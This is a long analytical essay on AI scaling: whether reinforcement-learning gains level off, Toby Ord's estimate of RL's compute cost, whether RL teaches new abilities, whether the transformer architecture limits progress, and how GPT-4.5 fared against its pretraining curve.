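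Raising the limit on reasoning length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. Larger batches, which use more problems per update, did the same, so a method that looks better in a short trial can be worse in a long run. Using a larger model, Scout, raised the ceiling most visibly, and it surpassed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute.

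A better pretrained model should gain more from RL because pretraining determines which problems the model can learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 16 attempts contains a success only 0.16% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the sets without one. If better pretraining raises the success rate to one in ten, a set contains a success 81% of the time. Because the gains from pretraining and RL depend on each other, it is misleading to ask whether RL has replaced pretraining.

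The ScaleRL formula also holds only for a fixed model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of problems. Its ceiling applies to that combination, and a developer can move on to a stronger model or harder problems.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Two companies have reported RL curves without describing a ceiling. In April 2026, Meta reported that the share of training problems Muse Spark solved grew log-linearly with the number of training steps, meaning it rose by the same amount with each tenfold increase in steps. This held whether the measure was success on a single attempt or at least one success in 16 attempts. Accuracy on problems outside the training set also rose smoothly. In June 2026, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* described "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" for a model with a trillion parameters, about 35 billion of them active for each token. The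 model was trained on no examples of written-out reasoning before RL began, and the finished version scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

A model that scores 97% on a set of problems can gain only three more points on it, but if the developer keeps adding harder problems, performance could keep improving for a long time through many successive S-curves.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two curves on the same data. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then extended training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over those first 200 steps, the curves were often almost indistinguishable. Both explained over 99% of the variance in the average score, and between about 85% and 99% on individual benchmarks.

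The reason is that the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when compute is on a logarithmic axis. Near Cmid, the share of the total gain is roughly

1/2 + (B/4) · ln(C/Cmid)

which is the equation of a straight line in ln C. With B = 1, the line and the S-curve compare as follows.

| RL compute | S-curve, share of the total gain | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Cmid / 3 | 25% | 23% |
| Cmid | 50% | 50% |
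| 3 × Cmid | 75% | 77% |
| 10 × Cmid | 91% | 108% |
| 100 × Cmid | 99% | 165% |

The two formulas differ by less than three percentage points over a ninefold range of compute, which is less than the noise in most benchmarks. Beyond that range they diverge quickly. Cheng and colleagues also derived both from a simplified model of training in which RL gradually raises the probability of choosing a strategy that works. This gives them some theoretical support, but the derivation assumes a single training problem and a late stage in which only the choice of strategy still changes.

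Neither shape consistently fit the extended runs better. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for mathematics and for the average score held up well to about twice the compute, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. So when a company reports a log-linear climb, it shows that the run hadn't yet flattened, but the run could still level off with somewhat more compute.

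Fitting an S-curve to a short run doesn't reveal the ceiling either, because the fitted value depends more on the formula than on the data. For the model trained on both subjects, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was 0.485 when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they used steps. The model trained only on mathematics had a fitted ceiling of 1.000 on the same test, with the curve's midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours.

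The unit on the horizontal axis also affects how good the returns look. Models tend to write longer solutions as training proceeds, so later steps take more compute. In Cheng's runs, the straight lines were about 1.4 times as steep when plotted against steps as when plotted against GPU-hours, which implies that GPU-hours grew roughly as the number of steps to the power of 1.4. At that rate, ten times as many steps would take about 25 times as much compute. Meta plotted its curves against steps, so Muse Spark's return on compute may be lower than the slopes suggest.

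### Gains that don't always travel

Khatri and colleagues mostly measured progress on problems like those in training. Cheng and colleagues also tested their models on other tasks, with mixed results. The table shows scores on the same mathematics problems before and after RL.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
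| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Training on mathematics improved Qwen's planning but worsened its use of tools, while Gemma showed the opposite pattern. In one failure, Qwen made the correct tool call, then invented further exchanges and repeated the call, which made its answer wrong. More training on tool use could presumably fix this. But if gains in one field don't reliably carry over to others, a developer has to build checkable tasks for every field that matters, and no curve of score against compute includes that cost.

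### Ord's 10,000-fold rule

A run that flattens after two tenfold increases in compute can still be a good investment if those increases are cheap, but Toby Ord argues that they soon won't be. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares the two panels of OpenAI's o1 chart, which plot accuracy on AIME against RL compute and inference compute. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the RL compute.

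The RL line is roughly half as steep as the inference line, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. To match the gain from 100 times the inference compute, a developer would need about 10,000 times the RL compute. Ord checked this against a later OpenAI chart on another version of AIME, where accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and its successor, o3. The estimate of 10,000 is rounded, because going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times the RL compute at the first chart's slope and 7,400 times at the later chart's.

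Ord also compared successive models at different lengths of reasoning. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3. Ord notes that this would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but he doesn't know how much it had, so the comparison doesn't test the rule.

RL initially used very little compute compared with pretraining, so developers could multiply it without adding much to the total compute used for training.

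| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Effect of the last tenfold increase in RL on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, was near the top of this table, with RL compute equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. In July 2025, a chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that RL on its Grok 4 model had used as much compute as pretraining. Once the two are equal, each further tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by between five and ten.

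Ord estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times the RL compute. Grok 4's developers trained it on 200,000 chips, so a run a million times larger would need five data centres of that size in place of each chip. The million-fold estimate is the least certain number in his essay because it relies on a second exchange rate, between inference and pretraining compute, and errors in the two rates multiply. He takes the second rate partly from a 2021 study of board games.

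In the October post *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he expected perhaps one more jump from cheap RL and wrote that developers "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence." He softened this in the November version, writing that they "may be losing" that ability and allowing for another jump or two.

### One verdict after thousands of tokens

Ord's proposed explanation is that RL provides little information per unit of compute. Pretraining provides feedback on every token, whereas in RL on checkable tasks a model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single grade, which carries at most one bit of information. Ord puts RL's information per unit of compute at less than a ten-thousandth of pretraining's.

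This can explain why RL takes so much compute, but it doesn't by itself explain why RL's curve is less steep. If every lesson takes 10,000 times as much compute, the whole curve shifts right by four powers of ten on a logarithmic axis and keeps its slope. The slope falls only if the compute needed per lesson grows as training goes on.

Longer solutions have that effect, since each one is still graded only once. If their length grew in proportion to the number of steps, compute would grow as the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute would then allow only ten times as many steps, and the slope would halve. The power of 1.4 in Cheng's runs implies a smaller reduction in the slope, of just under 30%. Longer solutions are therefore plausibly part of the explanation, and developers can limit their length. Meta penalised Muse Spark for thinking too long, and on tests such as AIME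 the model went through a phase of solving problems with far fewer tokens.

### Thin data and falling prices

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the 10,000 figure. It objects that Ord read slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. The point about missing numbers is only partly fair, because his November version includes a copy of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range. The data are still thin, since they come from one company and mostly from one type of mathematics test.

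Epoch AI's better argument is that the slope depends on the method. In the ScaleRL experiments, the new recipe's curve rose more than twice as steeply as that of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek had used. Ord's rule is very sensitive to the slope, which determines how many tenfold increases in compute are needed. If OpenAI doubled the slope of its RL curve, the 10,000-fold increase would fall to 100-fold, and RL would scale as well as inference. ScaleRL ran at far smaller scale than o1 and o3, so nobody outside OpenAI knows whether such an improvement would carry over to those models. But OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the budget.

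The difference in slope is another sign that the two kinds of curve may measure different things. With B = 2, the ScaleRL formula takes a model from 10% to 90% of its total gain with nine times the compute. OpenAI's curve rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which would make B only about a third if the curve's limits are 0% and 100%. This may be because OpenAI's chart joins two models and includes new problems and methods, while ScaleRL's follows one model on one set of problems. Ord's rule may therefore describe the pace of a whole development programme, including its failed attempts, better than it describes the gains from a single well-managed training run.

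Ord worries more broadly that developers will depend on longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of answering every question. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes it was built from. He estimated how much better the new model would be if its reasoning were as short as the earlier model's, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

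| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The reasoning was up to 30 times as long on the MATH problems. Epoch AI answers that any given level of performance soon becomes cheap. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After adjusting for the price per token, the cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

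Falling token prices make last year's performance cheaper, but customers who want the best available model still pay for its long reasoning. Suppose each new generation needs ten times as many tokens per task. If the price per token falls tenfold a year, a new generation can arrive every year without raising the cost per task. If it falls fivefold a year, the same budget supports a new generation every 17 months, which limits the pace of progress but comes nowhere near stopping it.

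### What extra inference can't replace

Grok 4 is a harder case for Ord's exchange rate. Suppose it received 10,000 times as much RL as an early version that had just finished pretraining. Under the rule, the early version should match the finished model with 100 times the inference compute. Few people would expect that, because a model without that RL tends to ramble or repeat itself in very long outputs.

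Ord's own account supports the objection, since he says RL taught models to make productive use of much longer chains of thought. He attributes 28 points on MATH to longer reasoning in his table, but the older model could not have gained them simply by writing 30 times as much. The gain required both RL and longer reasoning, so any division of it between the two is partly arbitrary. Epoch AI similarly argues that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference could have achieved before.

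The exchange rate is most useful for comparing models that can already reason at length, on tasks they can sometimes solve. Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way for developers to raise these models' scores on such tasks. The comparison doesn't apply to tasks a model can't solve, where the question is how much RL can add.

### New abilities or better odds?

RL might teach a model things it could not do before, or it might only make it more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with Pass@N, the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. For a problem it solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

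1 - (1 - p)^N

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 0.5% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average Pass@1 across the two problems rises from about 15% to 45%, but average Pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and co-authors found in 2025 that RL models solved more problems than the original models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. Critics could conclude that RL only sharpens abilities that a model gained in pretraining. The ProRL study reached the opposite conclusion the same year. Its researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks, with safeguards to keep its answers varied, and reported that it found solutions the original model didn't.

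Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. The table shows Qwen3-14B before and after RL on mathematics.

| Test | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100.0% → 97.5% |
| BoxNet (a puzzle) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

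Gemma's Pass@1024 fell on all three mathematics tests but rose from 16% to 30% on BoxNet. So coverage tended to shrink where the original model could already solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, and it grew most where success was rare.

The losses in mathematics are weaker evidence than they look. Each AIME set has 30 problems. Qwen's decline on AIME 2024 comes from two of them. The original model had solved one three times and the other once in 1,024 attempts. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which the trained model solved only once. Neither change is statistically significant. On AIME 2024, the trained model was still ahead at 256 attempts.

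Lucky guesses also make these comparisons harder to interpret. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts on 64% of problems. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing would succeed within 16 attempts on 99% of questions. A model that keeps giving the same answer can therefore lose coverage there without losing any ability. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wen and co-authors suggesting that such comparisons could change if the reasoning were checked as well as the final answer.

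Programming gives firmer evidence, because a working program is hard to guess. After training on both mathematics and code, Qwen solved 12 CodeContests problems that the original model had never solved, but failed on 22 that the original had solved. The original solved one of those 22 in 375 of 1,024 attempts, using an efficient method based on sorting. The trained model failed every time, and all its programs ran too slowly. On a problem about switching on lamps, however, the trained model succeeded 74 times, while the original failed in all 1,024 attempts. Chance can't account for either change, so RL can make a model stop finding a method it used to find easily and start finding one it almost never found.

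To see what had changed, the researchers used another language model to sort the solutions to 240 problems by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 attempts. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

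Pass@N has the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues prove that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise or lower coverage at any given number of attempts. Even BoxNet's rise from 34% to 51% is compatible with sharpening. The results also don't test Meta's claim, based on success in 16 attempts, that RL left Muse Spark's reasoning as varied as before. Qwen's score at 16 attempts on AIME 2024 rose from 51% to 67%, although its coverage at 1,024 attempts fell.

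If RL mainly makes rare successes common, its ceiling should depend heavily on the pretrained model, as the comparison between Scout and the smaller model suggests. RL would then be a poor substitute for better pretraining over the long run, but its gains would not be trivial. To benefit from a pretrained model that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, a user has to pay for every attempt and recognise the correct one. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that, but someone asking for a medical opinion can't.

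## Whether attention itself is the limit

Nearly all the scaling curves described so far come from transformers, so they can't show whether another design would have done better. Evidence that the architecture is the bottleneck could be another kind of network with a larger exponent, so that its advantage grows with compute, or one that learns a task transformers fail at every size. A design that only lowers the coefficient would still save compute, but it would improve at the same rate as transformers.

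### Steeper curves and lower curves

When Sam Altman bet on another architecture, he compared the gain he expected to that of transformers over LSTMs, the recurrent networks they replaced. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the best-known case of a changed scaling exponent. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers but fell behind on later tokens, where there was more context to use.

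Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text and subtracted the same irreducible loss from both. The remaining, reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers, so halving it would take about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and 1,700 times with a transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated the transformer's advantage at about seven times, but a single figure can't describe the advantage because it grows with scale.

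The models in this experiment had at most 29 million parameters, and the larger gains are extrapolations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the advances they count made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023, mostly because transformers replaced LSTMs. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, that estimate could range from 485 to 35,860 times. Their LSTMs also had only one layer, although a two-layer version did worse, and learned from only 32 tokens at a time.

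Gundlach and colleagues then replaced four components of a modern transformer with older equivalents, and the exponent hardly changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. So most refinements since 2017 have lowered the curve without making it steeper. They add that a design with a steeper curve could look unimpressive in small experiments, or even worse than a transformer. A disappointing small trial is therefore weak evidence against a new architecture unless researchers also measure the slope.

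*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google, 2022) compared ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Several did better than the standard transformer at some sizes, but none improved as quickly as compute increased. The transformer's slope was 0.54, against 0.25 for the Performer, which approximates attention with less compute. These slopes come from straight-line fits with no term for irreducible loss, so they aren't comparable with the exponents above.

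Slopes can also be misleading. The Switch Transformer, which uses only part of its network for each token, had a slope of just 0.23. Yet one version reached a lower loss than a standard transformer that used 50% more compute. The slope was low partly because Tay and colleagues scaled the largest version badly, as they admit.

In their experiments, a standard transformer and a Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the network, both reached a loss of 1.61. After further training, the standard model scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and the Funnel model 68.0. The finding that models with equal loss have equal capabilities may therefore not hold for every architecture.

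Newer recurrent networks avoid a major weakness of LSTMs because they can train on all positions of a text in parallel. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared one of these networks, xLSTM, with transformers in 672 training runs. For the same compute, xLSTM had a lower loss across almost five orders of magnitude. But loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate for both, with exponents of 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.047 to 0.050 for transformers. Both sets are low because the fits include the irreducible loss, a practice that Barkeshli and colleagues warn against.

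When Beck and colleagues plotted loss against model size, the best xLSTM and transformer models fell close to a single line. xLSTM's advantage therefore seems to come from needing less computation, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. The team includes xLSTM's developers, and it measured only loss, not performance on tasks.

Hybrids keep some attention layers and replace the rest with recurrent ones. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer, with a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet. Across models of 60 million to one billion parameters, they found no reliable difference in the exponents. When they set all exponents to 0.22, the hybrid's data coefficient was 83.7 and the transformer's 94.9. That 12% reduction is worth more than it sounds, since matching the hybrid's data term would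 take the transformer

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) = 1.8

times as much text. The advantage held up at a larger scale. A hybrid with 7 billion parameters reached the loss of its Olmo 3 counterpart with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on the knowledge test MMLU with 49% fewer.

| Comparison with a standard transformer | Exponent or slope | Height of the curve | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Gundlach) | Lower: 0.067 against 0.093 | Growing disadvantage | Up to 29 million |
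| Nine alternatives (Tay) | Lower for all nine | Some better at certain sizes | 15 million to 40 billion |
| xLSTM (Beck) | Almost equal | Better | 80 million to 7 billion |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid (Merrill) | No reliable difference | Better | 60 million to 1 billion, checked at 7 billion |

Other studies add little. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) fitted scaling curves to transformers and to Mamba, another recurrent design known as a state-space model, but its compute budgets differ by only a factor of 20, too little to separate similar exponents. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found similar trends for standard attention and a version that uses less compute, in models that process images. The main exception is *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026), which reports that a form of attention requiring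 less compute raised the training exponent by a factor of 1.39. That result is for recommendation models, and nobody has shown the same effect in language models.

Modern recurrent networks roughly match the transformer's scaling exponent without attention, which suggests that attention neither produces nor limits the exponent. This fits Liu and Gore's theory, in which the exponents come from other features of the network.

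### What attention costs

The best-known weakness of attention is the amount of computation it needs for long texts. It compares each token with every earlier token, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples the work.

At ordinary lengths this is a small part of the total. A standard layer with representations of length d has about 12d² parameters and therefore spends about 24d² operations on each token. Comparing a token with n earlier ones and averaging their values takes another 4nd. The two are equal when

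n = 6d

With d = 4,096, a typical width for a model with 7 billion parameters, attention takes up most of the compute only after about 25,000 tokens. It matters most for whole books, large programs and long chains of reasoning.

A recurrent network avoids this problem by compressing what it has read into a state of fixed size. In Merrill and colleagues' comparison, a standard attention layer needs 512 mebibytes to store 32,000 tokens, while a Gated DeltaNet layer, which is recurrent, needs about one. But the recurrent layer can't keep every detail. When the researchers asked networks to retrieve one entry from a list of zeros and ones, transformers remained almost perfect, but with 128 entries the recurrent network was right only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hybrids keep some attention layers for this reason.

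Quadratic cost makes long contexts expensive, but it doesn't stop a transformer from learning anything. A claim about ability needs a different argument.

### What a transformer can't do in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps before it predicts the next token. Theorists have shown that everything it can compute in one pass belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, though the circuits may become much wider as the input grows.

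The shell game is probably outside TC⁰. Someone places five objects in a row, swaps pairs of them many times and asks where one ended up. The order of the swaps matters, and attention is poorly suited to applying a long series of changes in order. The game is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the game at every length.

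Some recurrent networks can keep track of a series of swaps because they update their state after each one. Merrill and colleagues tested this with short programs that repeatedly swap the values of variables. The transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of swaps grew, while Gated DeltaNet and the hybrid remained nearly perfect. When the task combined swaps with looking up an entry in a list, only the hybrid succeeded reliably.

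This is the strongest evidence that attention alone lacks an ability, but it doesn't establish that there is a task transformers can't learn at any size. The proof assumes that the depth stays fixed while the input grows. A deeper transformer can handle more swaps, because it can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps, and 20 for about a million. If each round takes a layer or two, a few dozen layers are enough in principle for a million swaps. However, the experiment suggests that training often doesn't find this method.

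### How writing out the steps lifts the limit

The bound applies to a single pass, but a reasoning model makes a new pass for every token it writes. In the shell game, it can write down the positions of all five objects after the first swap. On the next passes it reads that line, applies one more swap and writes a new line. Each pass needs to do only a little work, and the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text instead of being limited by the number of layers. Theorists have shown that a transformer with no limit on how much it can write could in principle carry out any computation.

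The content of the notes matters, not just the extra tokens. A transformer processes blank tokens added to its input in parallel, and Merrill and colleagues point out that it remains within TC⁰. Written steps help because each one depends on the last. They also require the model to look up exactly what it wrote earlier, which attention does well.

This removes the formal limit, but a thousand swaps require a thousand written lines, which the user pays for, and one wrong line can spoil everything after it. A recurrent or hybrid network that tracks the objects internally might do the same job with far less text. For tasks like this, the choice of architecture therefore affects cost and reliability more than it affects what the model can do.

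### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many critics took as evidence that reasoning models can't really reason. The paper tested models on puzzles that could be made harder step by step, for instance by adding disks or blocks. It compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3.

On easy puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models were more accurate. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, though the reasoning models reached zero at a higher difficulty.

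Small errors that add up over many steps, as in Sinha and colleagues' formula, are enough to cause such a collapse. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, takes at least 2ⁿ - 1 moves. The table shows the formula's results for a model that knows the method perfectly.

| Disks | Moves | No slip at 99% accuracy per move | No slip at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
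| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically 0% | practically 0% |

A model that gets 999 out of every 1,000 moves right still goes from near-certain success to near-certain failure when the puzzle grows by seven disks.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised further objections. The models could write only a limited amount, so some failures may reflect the length of the answer. Some puzzles had no solution, yet the scoring program counted them as failures. A long solution also isn't necessarily a difficult one, so the comment recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that generates the moves. One author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing and thanks readers for finding an error in an earlier draft.

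Unsolvable puzzles invalidate only the results on those puzzles, and an output limit can explain failures only where the list of moves is very long. The point about length is a more serious objection, because it means the study partly measured how reliably models carry out a known procedure. Critics can fairly answer that reliability is what users need, and that a simple computer program solves the Tower of Hanoi without error.

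Either way, we can infer little about attention from the result. The experiment compared models with and without written reasoning, so it can't show whether another architecture would have lasted longer. The limit on long procedures has also been rising, since GPT-5 later carried out more than 2,000 additions in one turn in Sinha and colleagues' test.

### Transformers that are no longer the 2017 design

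Leading developers have already changed much of the original transformer. One common change, the mixture of experts used in the Switch Transformer, replaces the ordinary network in a layer with many smaller ones, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout both use only part of their networks for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that a mixture of experts roughly halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, which again lowers the curve.

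Attention has changed too. Epoch AI describes several approaches in open models:

- OpenAI's gpt-oss models use sliding-window attention, which compares each token only with a fixed number of recent ones.
- Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 have three layers of linear attention, whose cost grows in proportion to the text, for every layer of full attention. This cuts the quadratic part of the cost to a quarter.
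- Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash replace the remaining full-attention layers with sparse attention, which can reach the whole text but makes fewer comparisons.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose the architecture of their main models, so in 2026 Epoch AI looked for indirect evidence. Its researchers sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, switched off reasoning and timed how long each model took to produce its first token. During most of that time the model is processing the prompt. They fitted

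time = α + βx + γx²

where x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. Full attention should produce a clearly positive γ.

| Model | γ | Time for 10,000 more tokens, at 100,000 | Time for 10,000 more tokens, at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 0.07 s | 0.22 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 0.14 s | 0.32 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | -0.2 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

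The last two columns use a straight line for the Claude models. The times for both GPT-5.6 models clearly curve, and GPT-6 Astra's do too. Sonnet's times grow almost linearly. The Opus measurements are noisy enough to fit either a straight line or a curve nearly as pronounced as Sol's.

Anthropic therefore probably relies much less on full attention than OpenAI, at least in Sonnet. We can't tell from the measurements what it uses instead, because sliding windows, sparse attention and recurrent layers could all produce a nearly straight line. The measurements also include queue and network delays, and a company might handle long prompts differently from short ones. OpenAI's designs also vary, since γ was 59% lower in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol.

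The curvature also doesn't show that OpenAI's models have reached a limit. According to the fitted curves, Terra and Sonnet both take about 11 seconds to process 850,000 tokens. For Sol, the quadratic term would overtake the linear one only at 1.1 million tokens, slightly more than the longest prompt Sol accepts. The time attention takes would become a serious obstacle at several million tokens. Because the data measure only speed, we can't use them to determine whether either design learns more from the same training compute.

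### Making "transformers have plateaued" testable

The claim that transformers have plateaued, as usually stated, can't be tested because it leaves "transformer" undefined. If a hybrid that uses attention in one of every four layers beat every earlier model, a defender could call it an improved transformer and a critic could call it the replacement. Sara Hooker's statement that the transformer is dead has the same problem.

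Proponents could make the claim testable by naming a rival design and predicting that it has a larger exponent when both designs train on the same data and the same irreducible loss is subtracted from each. A large difference would be easy to see. Over a thousandfold range of compute, a gap as big as the one between LSTMs and transformers would change the ratio of the two reducible losses by about 20%. Beck and colleagues covered a wider range and found no such gap in xLSTM's favour. Small differences are much harder to detect. Merrill and colleagues' separate fits imply compute exponents of 0.115 for the transformer and 0.111 for the hybrid, which would change the ratio by only 3%, well within the uncertainty.

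Critics could instead name a task and predict that transformers will fail it, however deep they are and however much they write before answering, while another design learns it. The shell game is such a task only for a transformer of fixed depth that answers in a single pass. LeCun, Sutton and Marcus have named broader abilities, such as planning and continual learning, but researchers would have to turn these into specific tasks and compare both designs on them after training on the same data.

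On current evidence, the language-model designs that beat the standard transformer do so by lowering the scaling curve. That gives developers a good reason to replace some of their attention layers, as several already have. It doesn't show that attention held the older models back, and no published comparison of scaling exponents reaches the scale of the largest models.

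## What frontier models since 2024 show

AI models have kept improving since the press reported a slowdown in November 2024, and on most measures they have improved faster than before. Forecasts that overall progress was about to level off were therefore wrong. Developers trained some larger models, used far more reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer and improved the software around them. Because they made these changes at the same time, it is hard to tell which ones produced the improvement, and higher scores alone can't show which ones still improve models.

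### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The best evidence for a plateau came in February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5, previously known as Orion. According to Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, the company was aiming for another tenfold increase in compute and had to spread the training over several clusters because no single cluster had enough. Customers paid 15 times as much per input token as they did for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, and ten times as much per output token. Yet GPT-4.5 disappointed most observers. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as "a big disaster".

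tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* argues that GPT-4.5, though disappointing, matched its scaling curve. The evidence comes from Meta's Llama 3 family. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. Its methods had little time to improve between releases, so differences in the models' scores should mostly reflect compute. tmychow estimated how benchmark scores in this family rise with pretraining compute, then used that estimate to predict the scores of a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the predictions.

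This is decent evidence against a collapse in returns, but the test is lenient. OpenAI presumably improved its methods in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so GPT-4.5 should have beaten a forecast based on compute alone. Meta also trained its two smallest models partly on the outputs of larger ones. That raises their scores relative to the compute they used, which flattens the family's line and makes the forecast for GPT-4.5 easier to beat.

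The losses OpenAI published for its own models in late 2026 are consistent with tmychow's analysis. GPT-4.5 was the one model between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 with a clearly lower loss, so the larger run did improve prediction. Epoch AI also includes it in its list of record-setting models, as a model that doesn't reason before it answers. It scored in the 130s on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached about 142 two months earlier. GPT-4.5 showed diminishing returns in the sense that its gains didn't justify its cost, but there is little sign that it did worse than the pretraining curve predicted.

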